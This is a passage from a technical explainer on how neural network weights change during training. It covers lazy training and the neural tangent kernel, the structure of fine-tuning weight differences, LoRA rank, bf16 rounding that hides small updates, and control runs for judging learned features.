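Here W_0 contains all the network's weights at the start of training, and ΔW contains their changes. The gradient ∇f(x; W_0) gives the sensitivity of the output for input x to each weight at the start of training. The dot product multiplies each sensitivity by that weight's change and adds up the results. The approximation is linear in the weight change, but it can be a complicated function of x.

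Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy if the model stays close to its linearization until training stops. Any smooth model stays close to its linearization at the very start of training.

Suppose a model outputs the product of its two weights, ab, and training has to raise that output by 1. If both weights start at 10, raising each by 0.05 is enough. The linear approximation predicts an output of 101, and the true output is 10.05² = 101.0025. If both weights start at 0.1, the approximation predicts that each has to rise by 5, but this would give an output of 5.1² = 26.01 instead of 1.01. Actual training would stop when both weights reach about 1.005, where the output is about ten times as sensitive to each weight as it was at the start.

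For squared error, Chizat and colleagues separate these cases by multiplying the distance between the starting output and the target by the model's curvature (how fast its sensitivities change), then dividing by the squared length of the gradient. A result far below 1 indicates lazy training, but a larger one doesn't rule it out. In the example, it is 1/200 for the large starting weights and 50 for the small ones.

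The same gradients determine how training on one example affects the others. After a small gradient step on example x′, the output for x changes in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named this function in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that as the hidden layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, the kernel no longer depends on the random initial weights and stays constant during training. Lee and colleagues showed that in this limit the weights also follow the linear approximation. If the learning rate is small enough, a network of large width n stays within about 1/√n of its linearized copy throughout training.

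### Why a wide network can be lazy

A network with one hidden layer shows where the laziness comes from. Let

f(x) = s·Σ a_j·ReLU(w_j·x)

where the sum runs over n hidden neurons, w_j is neuron j's row of first-layer weights, a_j is its output weight and s is a fixed scaling factor. Suppose that the first-layer weights start as standard normal random numbers, the inputs have length 1, and each a_j is 1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. About half the neurons are then active on any given input.

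To raise the output for an input x, gradient descent shifts the row of every active neuron by δ·a_j·x, for some δ. This changes the neuron's value by δ·a_j. The output multiplies that change by s·a_j, so the signs cancel and each active neuron adds sδ. With n/2 active neurons, the output rises by snδ/2. Raising it by 1 therefore requires δ = 2/(sn), which is 2/√n if s = 1/√n, but 2 at any width if s = 1/n.

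| With 10,000 hidden neurons | s = 1/√n | s = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the starting output | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| Shift δ for a predicted rise of 1 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Active neurons that the shift turns off | 0.8% | 48% |
| Actual rise in the output | 0.996 | 0.70 |

In the first case, thousands of tiny shifts add up to the required change, and almost every neuron stays active on the same inputs, so the linear approximation is nearly exact. In the second, each neuron's value has to change by more than its typical starting size, so many neurons switch off and the approximation fails. Chizat and colleagues prove more generally that such networks become lazy as n grows whenever s·n grows without limit, but not at the critical scaling of 1/n.

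A network doesn't have to be wide to be lazy, though. Chizat and colleagues show that almost any model with a starting output of zero becomes lazy if we multiply its output by a large enough constant. They illustrate the effect of scale with a ReLU network of only 20 hidden neurons, trained on 15 points in the plane labelled by a three-neuron network. The training loss ended near zero whether the starting weights were small or large. But a plot of the weights' paths shows that the neurons that started small moved to the three directions of the labelling network, while those that started large hardly moved. In a larger version with 100 input dimensions, the error on new data rose as the starting weights grew.

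### What the weight change looks like in the lazy case

In lazy training with small gradient steps, each example's gradient stays as it was at W_0, so all its contributions to ΔW merge into one. For a network with a single output,

ΔW = Σ c_i·∇f(x_i; W_0)

where the sum runs over the training examples. The coefficient c_i is one number per example, and is positive if training mostly pushed that example's output up. In the network above, neuron j's row of the weight change is

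Δw_j = s·a_j·Σ c_i·x_i

where the sum covers only the examples that activated neuron j *before* training. The coefficients c_i are the same for every neuron. Rows differ only in which examples the random starting weights happened to select, and in the random output weight in front.

Suppose the task is to tell handwritten 8s from 3s, with a target of 1 for an 8 and −1 for a 3. Early in training, c_i is positive for the 8s and negative for the 3s. If a neuron has a positive output weight, its row of ΔW is a sum of 8s minus a sum of 3s. Drawn as an image, the row has bright strokes on the left, where an 8 has ink and a 3 doesn't. The neuron still responds to almost the same images as it did before training, even though the picture makes it look like a detector for the left half of an 8. The rows for neurons with negative output weights look similar, but with the colours reversed.

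The pictures are even more misleading with ten classes. Each example then has ten coefficients, which each neuron combines using its own ten random output weights. Different neurons therefore show different mixtures of digits, which is easy to mistake for specialization.

Lee and colleagues' solution for squared error also predicts the order in which patterns appear in the weight change. It splits the training errors along the principal directions of the kernel. A direction of strength λ adds a component to ΔW whose length is the initial error along that direction times (1 − e^(−ηλt))/√λ, where η is the learning rate and t the training time. Suppose one direction has λ = 10 because many images share it, another has λ = 0.1, and both start with an error of 1. At ηt = 0.01, their components have lengths of 0.030 and 0.003. After full convergence, the lengths are 0.32 and 3.2. A picture of ΔW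 from early in lazy training therefore mostly shows what the training images have in common, but rarer patterns can dominate one from a fully converged run.

In deeper networks, each hidden layer's ΔW is still a sum of outer products, but both factors come from the starting network. The inputs are the activations produced by W_0, and the backward signals pass through the starting weights of later layers. Stripes in a heatmap of ΔW show the layer's initial random features, weighted by how useful they were for the task.

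The lazy ΔW also works only with its own W_0. In the example with 10,000 neurons and s = 1/√n, the change raised the output by about 1 because the sign of every row matched the sign of that neuron's output weight. If we add the same ΔW to a network with a different random draw, only half of the shifted neurons are active on the input, and their signs no longer match, so their contributions mostly cancel and the output typically changes by about 0.01. Schuessler and colleagues' recurrent networks depended on their starting weights in a similar way, though they were not necessarily lazy.

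A lazy network differs from one with frozen hidden layers, even though its individual hidden neurons look frozen. Jacot and colleagues point out that individual activations change less as the width grows, but their collective change remains significant and lets the lower layers contribute to learning.

### Small changes do not prove laziness

Conversely, a tiny weight change doesn't necessarily mean that training was lazy, as Karkada (2024) explains in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*. Karkada requires, among other things, that a wide network's outputs improve at a rate independent of width and that every layer contributes. In a three-layer linear network, these requirements leave only one free choice, which Karkada calls richness. It sets how much the hidden activations change, from lazy training at one end to the maximal update parametrization at the other.

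In this setup, the network multiplies each stored weight matrix by a fixed number. For a middle layer of width n, one update changes the stored entries by about 1/n at every level of richness, but the starting entries are about 1 at the lazy end and 1/√n at the rich end. With n = 1,024, the update is therefore about 1/1,024 the size of the starting entries in the lazy network and 1/32 in the rich one. Either change would be hard to see in a heatmap of the trained weights. But the hidden activations change by about 1/32 of their size in the lazy network and by about their full size in the rich one.

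A network whose weights move less can even learn features faster, so ranking networks by the distance their weights travel can put them in the wrong order. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) trained wide two-layer ReLU networks on data labelled by a narrow one, and varied the balance between the layers' starting weights. When the first-layer weights started small and the output weights larger, the networks learned features rapidly. Many neurons changed which inputs activated them, although the weights moved very little overall. With the opposite imbalance, the weights had to move much further, and training was lazy at first.

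This makes sense because the direction of a ReLU neuron's weights determines which inputs activate it. A neuron whose weights go from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01) has moved by only 0.014, but it now responds to the second input instead of the first. This change is large relative to the neuron's own starting weights, but looks small relative to all the weights in the network, which include the much larger output weights.

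In the experiment on 200 CIFAR-10 photographs described earlier, Yang and colleagues measured the hidden activations and the last layer as well as the weights. The hidden layers have width n.

| Measured after training | Maximal update parametrization | Neural tangent parametrization |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change in hidden values | Roughly constant | Falls as 1/√n |
| Relative change of the middle matrix in spectral norm | Roughly constant | Falls as 1/√n |
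| Relative change of the middle matrix in Frobenius norm | Falls | Falls |
| Alignment of the last layer with its inputs | Roughly constant | Falls as 1/√n |

Alignment is the length of the last layer's output divided by the maximum possible length for an input of that size. Under both recipes, it starts at about 1/√n for a network of width n, because a random output layer is unrelated to its inputs. Under the maximal update parametrization, it grows during training until it no longer depends on the width. The Frobenius norm, the measure closest to what a heatmap shows, is the only measure that decreases under both recipes.

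Most practical networks follow neither recipe. They use the *standard* parametrization, in which the starting weights follow the usual rules and all layers share one learning rate. Lee and colleagues report that wide networks also become linear in this parametrization. Yang and colleagues argue that the outputs of wide networks can blow up, because the last layer starts too large and then aligns with its inputs. The two claims are compatible because the linear behaviour needs a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the network gets wider, while the blow-up argument assumes a fixed learning rate.

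Karkada tested the second case with a convolutional network on a small batch of CIFAR-10 images, using PyTorch's default starting weights. Training diverged at large widths, but Karkada had to use a learning rate of 1, ten times the rate in the other experiments, to see this at practical widths. Karkada suggests that standard networks of moderate width may behave much like networks in the maximal update parametrization. So you can't tell from the initialization rule alone whether a network trained lazily.

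### How to tell lazy training from feature learning

The most direct test for lazy training is to run the same inputs through the network before and after training and compare the hidden activations. Yang and colleagues divide the length of the change in the activation vector by the length of the original vector, then average over the inputs. For ReLU networks, Chizat and colleagues measure how often a neuron's on/off state for a test image is the same before and after training. Agreement near 100% strongly suggests lazy training, while two unrelated networks would agree about half the time if their neurons are on for half of the images.

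Using both measures is best. If weight decay halves a layer's weights and nothing else happens, the layer's values change by 50%, but every neuron still switches on for the same inputs. The on/off count, however, misses neurons that stay on but respond much more strongly to some inputs than before.

A second test is whether the kernel changed. This requires computing, before and after training, the gradient of the output for each of a few hundred inputs and a table of K(x, x′) for all pairs. Kunin and colleagues treat each table as one long list of numbers and measure the change as 1 minus the cosine between the two lists. This kernel distance is near 0 in lazy training and clearly above 0 in feature learning. For example, if the table for two inputs goes from rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) to rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), the distance is 1 − 2/(√2 × 2) = 0.29. At the start, a training step on either input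 changed only that input's output, but now it changes both outputs equally.

The kernel distance ignores changes in overall scale, so doubling every entry of the kernel gives a distance of 0 even though the kernel has not stayed constant. This matters in a case Kunin and colleagues describe, a linear network with one hidden neuron and tiny balanced starting weights. The neuron first turns towards the right direction and then grows, and while it grows, the kernel changes only in scale.

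The relative change in spectral norm is the easiest test to run, because it needs only the weights before and after training. It is most informative when we can train the same network at several widths, since a steady decline with width suggests lazy training. For a single network, there is no clear threshold for calling training lazy. Weight decay can also produce a large value by shrinking W_0, so it makes sense to fit and remove that shrinkage first.

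We can also test the linear approximation by applying half of the weight change. If the network is nearly linear along the line from W_0 to W_T, its outputs should change about half as much as they did in training. In the product example, half the weight change produces 49.9% of the rise when the weights start at 10, but only 30% when they start at 0.1. Failing this test shows that the network was not lazy, but passing it is weaker evidence because the test checks only one direction in the space of weights.

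The result of any of these tests can depend on when we apply it. When Kunin and colleagues started networks with larger first-layer weights, the networks trained lazily at first and learned features later. Researchers suspect a similar transition in *grokking*, where a network memorizes its training data and only much later starts to do well on new examples. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, Kunin and colleagues shortened this delay considerably by reducing the starting size of the embedding weights, which made up less than 6% of all the weights. A weight change measured before the transition could look quite different from one measured after it.

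### Where practical networks lie

Ordinary image classifiers do not train lazily. Chizat and colleagues showed this by forcing lazy training on two of them, VGG-11 and a ResNet. They widened the networks seven- or eightfold, multiplied the outputs by 10 million, and adjusted the loss to match. After training on CIFAR-10, on average 100% of the neurons' on/off states were the same as at the start.

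| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy training | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy training | 55.0% | 56.7% |

If ordinary training were lazy, it should have given about the same results as training that was forced to be lazy. The lazy networks did worse than even methods with fixed, unlearned features, which reached 82% to 84%.

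Lazy training doesn't always reduce accuracy as much as it did in these experiments. The lazy networks couldn't fit even their training data, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned kernel. A few of the kernel's directions are much stronger than the rest, and the network learns too slowly along the weak ones for them to matter in a normal training run. Chizat and colleagues also cite a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4%.

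Lee and colleagues found close agreement between real networks and their linearized copies, including for a wide residual network. This shows that practical architectures *can* train almost lazily with suitable settings. Chizat and colleagues don't dispute that, but they claim that the networks that perform well are far from the lazy regime.

More recent work also suggests that ordinary training is not lazy. Kunin and colleagues report that the kernel changes substantially early in training under standard initialization, and link this to changes in which neurons are active rather than to large changes in the weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says that linearized networks miss the strong feature learning of ordinary ones, and often lead to overestimates of how much data a network needs. For language models, Lauditi and colleagues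 observe that training on next-token prediction reshapes the whole bulk of singular values, which suggests that training them from scratch is not lazy either.

The degree of laziness can affect what first-layer pictures look like. Kunin and colleagues trained convolutional networks after dividing the first layer's starting weights by factors between 0.1 and 10, rescaling the last layer to compensate where necessary. The first-layer filters looked more like edge detectors when that layer learned faster than the rest, and less like them when it learned more slowly. Some of this difference may arise simply because dividing the starting weights by 10 also removes most of the random noise from a picture of the trained filters. Plotting ΔW instead would show how much of the improvement comes from better features.

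### Whether fine-tuning is lazy

Lazy training is more plausible in fine-tuning, because the base model can often do much of the new task already. Its starting output is then close to the target, which favours lazy training under Chizat and colleagues' criterion. Simon and colleagues write that recent evidence suggests language models are close to linear during fine-tuning, citing Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025).

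Even if this is right, the fine-tuning difference is more informative than a lazy weight change from a random start. The formula for ΔW is the same, but W_0 now contains the base model's weights. The layer inputs in the outer products are therefore features learned in pretraining, and the backward signals pass through trained layers. A pattern in the fine-tuning difference can show which of these features fine-tuning strengthened or weakened, but it would be wrong to conclude that fine-tuning created them.

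Near-linear fine-tuning would also make weight differences easier to combine. If a model's raw outputs stay linear in its weights over the whole range, adding the differences from two fine-tuning runs changes those outputs by the sum of the changes each run makes alone. This works only if both runs start from the same base model. There is no reason to expect a difference computed from one base model to work in another with a different random start, even if the two models behave alike.

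It is much less clear how far this applies to heavily post-trained models. If the change in weights is roughly perpendicular to the starting weights, Altaf's cosines of 0.20 to 0.60 for models specialized in mathematics or code correspond to changes 1.3 to 4.9 times as large as the starting weights. A linear approximation is unlikely to hold for changes that large. The instruction-following models with cosines of at least 0.99 changed by at most about 14%, which is compatible with either regime.

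For open models, the half-change test can help show, without any training, whether fine-tuning stayed in the linear regime. The test adds half of each weight's fine-tuning change to the base model, then compares the resulting model's raw next-token scores with those of the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompts. If the scores are not close to halfway between the two, fine-tuning has left the linear regime.

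## What differences between fine-tuned and base models look like

Fine-tuning usually changes a language model's weights by about a tenth of their size or less, which is too little to see in a heatmap of the fine-tuned weights. The change has its own pattern, but much of it is spread thinly over hundreds of directions, and the number format of released models can erase part of it.

### How large the difference is

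Altaf measured the size of the difference as its Frobenius norm divided by that of the base weights, which equals the ratio of their root-mean-square entry sizes. Across seven instruction-following models and their bases, this ratio ranged from 1.2% (Qwen2.5-1.5B) to 12.7% (Qwen3-0.6B), with the other five between 6% and 9%. On the earlier 256-level colour scale, an 8% change shifts a typical cell by 3.4 levels, compared with a spread of 43 levels in the base weights.

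Ai2 published OLMo 2 1B after each stage of training, so we can measure how much each stage of fine-tuning changed the weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, changed them by 9.8%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers, changed them by 0.4%, and reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good answers, changed them by 0.3%. A picture of the difference between the base and final models therefore shows almost entirely the changes from SFT. To see what a later stage changed, we have to subtract the weights before that stage from the weights after it.

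Models trained much further on code or mathematics can differ greatly from their bases. For two Qwen2.5 code models, the changes are 89% and 92% as large as the base weights, and for a mathematics model, 156%. If these changes were perpendicular to the base weights, the cosines between the models and their bases would be between 0.54 and 0.75, but Altaf's values range from 0.20 to 0.60. The 0.20 must belong to the mathematics model, since a cosine that low requires a change at least 98% as large as the base weights.

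If we treat the model as one large matrix, a cosine of 0.20 and a change of 156% imply a c of about 0.28 in the rescaled subtraction described earlier. The plain difference would then contain a negated copy of the base weights, scaled to 72%, so for models like this one it makes more sense to subtract cW_0 than W_0.

### Where the low-rank idea comes from

Many people expect a fine-tuning difference to consist of a few clean outer products. This expectation comes largely from LoRA, a cheap fine-tuning method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, tested on models up to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They froze W_0 and wrote the change as a product:

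W_T = W_0 + BA

Here B has only r columns and A has only r rows, so the change has rank at most r. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the change starts at zero. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix in GPT-3, a change of rank 1 takes 24,576 numbers instead of 151 million.

Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change needed for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", and their results fit this well. With rank-1 changes to two attention matrices per layer, GPT-3 scored 73.4% at turning questions into database queries and 91.3% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. With rank-64 changes, it scored 73.5% and 91.4%. When they compared the changes from a rank-8 run and a rank-64 run, only the leading directions overlapped much, and they suspected that the rest were mostly noise accumulated during training.

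Like the LoRA pretraining run described earlier, these results show only that a low-rank change is enough, not that ordinary training produces one. Hu and colleagues also did not expect a small rank to work for every task, giving the example of one in a language the base model had not learned.

They also examined what the change does to the base model. In one query matrix from the middle of GPT-3, the rank-4 change had a Frobenius norm of 6.91, about 11% of the matrix's own. Within the change's four input and output directions, the base weights had a norm of only 0.32, compared with 21.67 in their own four strongest directions and 0.02 in random ones. Fine-tuning apparently amplified something that was only weakly present in the base model, by a factor of about 20. The factor was only about 2 for the rank-64 change, so it depends heavily on the chosen rank.

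A LoRA change doesn't reliably show how full fine-tuning would have changed the weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that the two methods change the weights in structurally different ways, even when they do equally well on the task. In Altaf's summary, only LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights.

### A few strong directions and a long tail

Measurements of full fine-tuning seem to contradict the low-rank idea. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics produces weight changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of typical LoRA settings. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after RL or preference training and found that the changes had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank.

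Both results depend on how we count directions, because the same matrix can fairly be called "high rank" or "dominated by one direction". For example, a 100 × 100 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has rank 100, the maximum. Reaching 90% of the sum of its squared entries, the measure used in the first of these papers, takes 81 directions. But the leading direction alone accounts for about half of that sum, and the stable rank is about 2.

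Altaf found a milder version of this in the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B described earlier. The table shows averages over the model's 168 attention and feedforward matrices. The noise reference is the difference between two random initializations of the same model.

| Measure | Fine-tuning difference | Noise | Base weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 97.3% | 99.6% | 97.6% |
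| Singular values above 10% of the largest | 78.7% | 96.4% | 85.1% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the sum of squares | 54.1% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| Stable rank divided by the maximum rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 0.178 |
| Share of the sum of squares in the leading direction | 4.2% | 0.6% | 2.2% |

The weight change from fine-tuning looks almost like noise by the first measure, and Altaf initially believed it was noise. But it is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise by stable rank. The two measures give different results because the change has a few strong directions and many weak ones. The weak directions make up most of the first measure's count, while stable rank depends mainly on the strongest direction.

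The formula given earlier, mn/(√m + √n)² for an m × n matrix, predicts the stable rank of noise without a simulation. It gives 224, or 0.25 of the maximum, for the model's 896 × 896 query matrices and 67, or 0.53 of the maximum, for its 128 × 896 value matrices. Each matrix therefore has to be compared with noise of the same shape. Altaf measured almost exactly 0.25 in the value matrices, which is about half their noise level, but the same value in a query matrix would match the noise level. The query matrices averaged 0.032, an eighth of their noise level, so their heatmaps are the most likely to show stripes.

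The stripes will still be faint in a heatmap. A component with 4.2% of the sum of squares has entries about √0.042 ≈ 0.2 times as large as those of the whole difference, so the crossing stripes will appear under noise about five times as strong.

Altaf found the same pattern in 13 released pairs of base and fine-tuned models. Each difference matrix had an average of 22 to 243 singular values larger than any that noise of the same size would produce, depending on the pair. This concentration does not show what a model learned, since fine-tuning on text with scrambled word order produced even more of it.

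A picture of only the strongest directions in the weight difference leaves out part of what makes the model work, though perhaps not a large part for school mathematics problems. In an experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, keeping only the strongest directions, which held 41% of the sum of squares, lowered accuracy on 300 of these problems from 63.4% to 59.3%. Deleting only the weakest directions, which held 1.1%, had no measurable effect.

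Larger models can spread the change even more widely. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained a 32-billion-parameter code model twice from the same SFT checkpoint. One RL run used a reward that required programs to handle large inputs quickly, and the other used a looser reward. In the difference between the two models, the top ten singular values of each layer explained 10% to 19% of the variance (the sum of squares). In a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the top ten would explain about 1%, so the difference is far from random, but ten pictures per matrix would still miss more than 80% of it.

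Subtracting one run's weights from the other's, rather than a base model's from its fine-tuned version's, removes whatever both runs learned. This makes it a good way to isolate the effect of the reward, although the difference also contains random variation from both runs.

Almost all 64 layers changed by nearly the same amount, so a plot of the size of the change per layer would not show which layers affected behaviour most. When Zheng and colleagues swapped layers between the two models, layers 24 to 31 accounted for about half of the shift in behaviour, while the first and last 16 layers had almost no effect.

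### Why the singular values of the weights hardly move

Several studies compare the singular values of the base and fine-tuned weights directly, without subtracting the weights, and mostly find very little change. *GRRR* (2026) examined 29 steps of post-training (the fine-tuning that follows pretraining) and found that the overall shape of the singular value spectrum hardly changed. In one model, the fine-tuning difference had a stable rank of 382, well above the 109 to 184 typical of pretrained weights, but adding it to the base weights changed their stable rank by only about 5.

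He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, drew heatmaps of the ratio of each singular value after post-training to its value before. The ratios were nearly uniform across layers, except for tiny fluctuations among the smallest singular values. In models trained to reason at length, the attention output matrices had higher ratios than the other matrices. The left and right singular vectors of each matrix rotated by nearly the same amounts. They conclude that post-training rescales and rotates a structure built during pretraining.

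That may be true, but any small change would look similar. No singular value can move by more than the spectral norm of the change, so if the change is small, the large singular values have ratios close to 1. The reference pair, which showed no regular pattern, was Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Altaf found that the two differ by 156%, so the contrast may come from the size of the change rather than the type of training.

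The left and right singular vectors (the u's and v's) rotate by matching amounts because, when two singular values are close together, a tiny change is enough to mix their directions almost equally on both sides. For example, if the top right entry of the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) rises from 0 to 0.01, the singular values barely move, from 1.01 and 1 to 1.012 and 0.998, but the u's and v's both turn by about 22°.

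This also explains why the leading directions are the most stable, since the largest singular values tend to be far apart. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, found that the leading singular vectors of language and vision models stay closely aligned with the base model's after fine-tuning, and that weaker components are less aligned. They attribute the stability mainly to the small size of the change. In some cases the change was as strong as the base weights, but the directions stayed stable because the change pointed along them.

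Researchers disagree about how much the rotations matter. When Yu and colleagues put the base model's singular vectors back into a small fine-tuned language model, its performance hardly changed. Jin, Lv and colleagues (*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, 2025) fine-tuned two larger models on a card game and also found nearly constant singular values, but they report that the rotations drove performance on a variant of the game with different rules. The leading directions had turned by 25° to 30°. The results may differ because Jin, Lv and colleagues trained long enough to overfit.

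An unchanged spectrum is weak evidence of how deep a change goes. Altaf examined a claim that post-training is superficial because the *effective rank* of the weights (a count of directions based on the entropy of the singular values) barely changes. In Qwen3-0.6B, real post-training changed the effective rank by 0.13%. A random change of the same size ruined the model but changed the effective rank by only 0.5%.

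### How rounding hides small changes

Released models usually store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with only 8 significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a stored weight of that size stays the same unless training moves it by more than about 0.00006. The gaps are wider between larger numbers. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the smallest change that registers at roughly 1/256 of the weight.

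If the training program itself keeps the weights in bf16, it permanently loses small updates. With a learning rate of 0.00001, an Adam step moves a weight by about that amount, and rounding then returns the weight to its previous value. After 1,000 steps in the same direction, a weight of 0.02 should have moved by 0.01, but it has not moved. For this reason, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed in Altaf's first fine-tuning runs. With 32-bit weights (fp32), only about one in 100,000 stayed the same.

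Losing these updates can hurt training. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) cites a robot-control model that scored 10 when trained entirely in bf16 and 90 with fp32 or mixed precision. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) found that language models learn more slowly in RL with bf16 than with fp16, a 16-bit format with finer steps.

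Many training programs avoid most of this by accumulating the small updates in an fp32 master copy and rounding only the copy that the model computes with. Looking only at the rounded copy can still make it look as if few weights changed. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared both copies of a 30-billion-parameter model before and after individual updates during RL. Fewer than 1% of the bf16 weights changed, but more than 99.4% of the fp32 weights did.

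A rough estimate of the share of unchanged weights in a released model depends only on how large the changes are relative to the base weights. The estimate assumes that the base weights and their changes are independent and normally distributed, and that a stored weight stays the same if its change is less than half the gap to the next bf16 number.

| Difference | Relative size | Predicted share unchanged | Share Altaf measured |
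|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, post-training | 12.7% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction-following version | 7.8% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-following version | 1.2% | 15% | 14.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO stage | 0.4% | 39% | 38.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL stage | 0.3% | 47% | 51.6% |

The match is close, even though the calculation assumes that training changed every weight. Training could therefore have produced the zeros in these differences without singling out particular weights.

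This matters for the well-known claim that RL updates only a small subnetwork. Mukherjee and colleagues based that claim on finding that RL and preference training left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged in ten released models, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. All of their models were in bf16, and they counted any change of up to 0.00001 as no change. With an almost exact comparison, the unchanged share for one model drops from 96% to 72%. By the calculation above, a change to every weight that was 0.15% as large as the weights would leave about 68% of them unchanged after rounding to bf16.

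Other evidence in the paper also fits rounding. Two runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights, with about 60% overlap compared with 37% expected by chance. Some overlap beyond chance is expected because both runs started from the same base model and small weights cross a rounding boundary most easily. Training only the subnetwork reproduced the full model almost exactly. Freezing the other weights should make little difference, because the model computes with bf16 weights and changes that never cross a boundary can't affect its outputs.

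RL and SFT do differ, at least in how much they change the weights. Even with a comparison designed for bf16, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL, against 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this sparsity mainly to training data that resemble the model's own outputs. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* instead attributes it primarily to the learning rate, and cites a finding that the sparsity disappears in pure fp32 training.

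Rounding can also turn a low-rank change into a high-rank one. Suppose the stored weights have rows of about (0.02, 0.004) and (0.005, 0.03), and training adds 0.00005 to every entry, a rank-1 change. The two large weights round back to their old values. The two small weights, whose representable values are closer together, each move up by two steps, or about 0.00006. The stored difference has rows (0, 0.00006) and (0.00006, 0), which has rank 2. So we should expect rounding a small, smooth change to produce a difference that is "sparse but full-rank".

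Altaf simulated the rounding errors for the released pairs to see how much of each difference they could explain. For most pairs, at least 91% of the singular values were larger than any that rounding alone could produce. The share was only 13% for the DPO stage of OLMo 2 and 3% for the RL stage.

In a heatmap of such a small difference, the blank cells fall mostly where the base weights are large. A viewer could easily mistake this for a map of where training acted. The simplest check is to count the entries that are exactly zero before drawing the heatmap. If there are many, plotting the fine-tuned weights against the base weights shows whether the zeros are concentrated among the large weights.

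### What to expect in each plot

The table describes what typical differences should look like. The middle column assumes an fp32 master copy and bf16 release files.

| Plot | Full fine-tuning, change of about 8% | Change below 0.5%, stored in bf16 | LoRA with rank r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of ΔW | Static with faint stripes | Many blank cells, mostly where base weights are large | Clear stripes at rank 1 or 2, a denser weave at higher ranks |
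| Row and column norms of ΔW | Uneven where the strongest directions are concentrated | Partly an effect of the sizes of the base weights | Set by at most r patterns |
| Leading SVD component of ΔW | A real pattern, but often only a few percent of the change | A real pattern on top of rounding noise | At least 1/r of the change |
| Final against starting weights | A narrow band around the diagonal | Points on the diagonal, and others in steps that widen for larger weights | A narrow band around the diagonal |
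| Singular values of ΔW | Tens to hundreds above the noise, then a long tail | A few strong values, then a tail that may be mostly rounding | At most r values, plus a weak tail if someone merged the change into bf16 weights |
| Singular values of W_T | Almost the same as the base model's | The same as the base model's | Sometimes a few new large values |

The last column gives a quick way to recognize a model fine-tuned with LoRA. If the singular values of every matrix's difference drop sharply after the same small number of values, such as 8 or 16, that number is probably the rank the developer chose. It doesn't show how many directions the task needed.

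## Testing whether a pattern in the change is a learned feature

Stripes or large singular values that don't appear in a noise reference show that training affected a matrix, but they don't show what the model learned. Every update combines a layer's inputs with the gradients passed back to it, so training leaves structure even when the data contain almost nothing to learn. Before calling a pattern a learned feature, we need to know at least whether it would also have appeared with such data and whether the model uses it.

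### Control runs

A control run starts from the same W_0 as the original run and differs only in the factor being tested. A pattern that appears in both runs is not evidence of that factor's effect. For a network trained from scratch on handwritten digits, a good control uses the same images with shuffled labels. Under SGD, each row of the control's first-layer weight change is still a weighted sum of digit images, so pen strokes in a row are not evidence that the neuron learned to recognize a digit.

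Altaf ran controls for fine-tuning on two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. Altaf fine-tuned each model separately on instructions with example answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with each article's words shuffled. All runs used the same optimizer settings and number of training tokens. The table gives the stable rank of the weight change as a share of the maximum rank, averaged over matrices.

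| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Noise reference | 0.436 | 0.354 |

On its own, the low stable rank of the instruction run is not evidence of an effect specific to instruction training, because training on Wikipedia or code gave almost the same value in Qwen. In SmolLM2, stable rank varied with the type of data by far more than the 0.0003 it changed with a new seed and data sample, but the value for instructions still fell between those for Wikipedia and code.

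Training length also matters. Python files are long, so the code runs took about 700 steps and the instruction runs about 1,850. When Altaf trained on code for as many steps as on instructions, the stable rank rose to 0.114 in Qwen and 0.042 in SmolLM2. That required about 2.6 times as many tokens, so no single control could match both steps and tokens.

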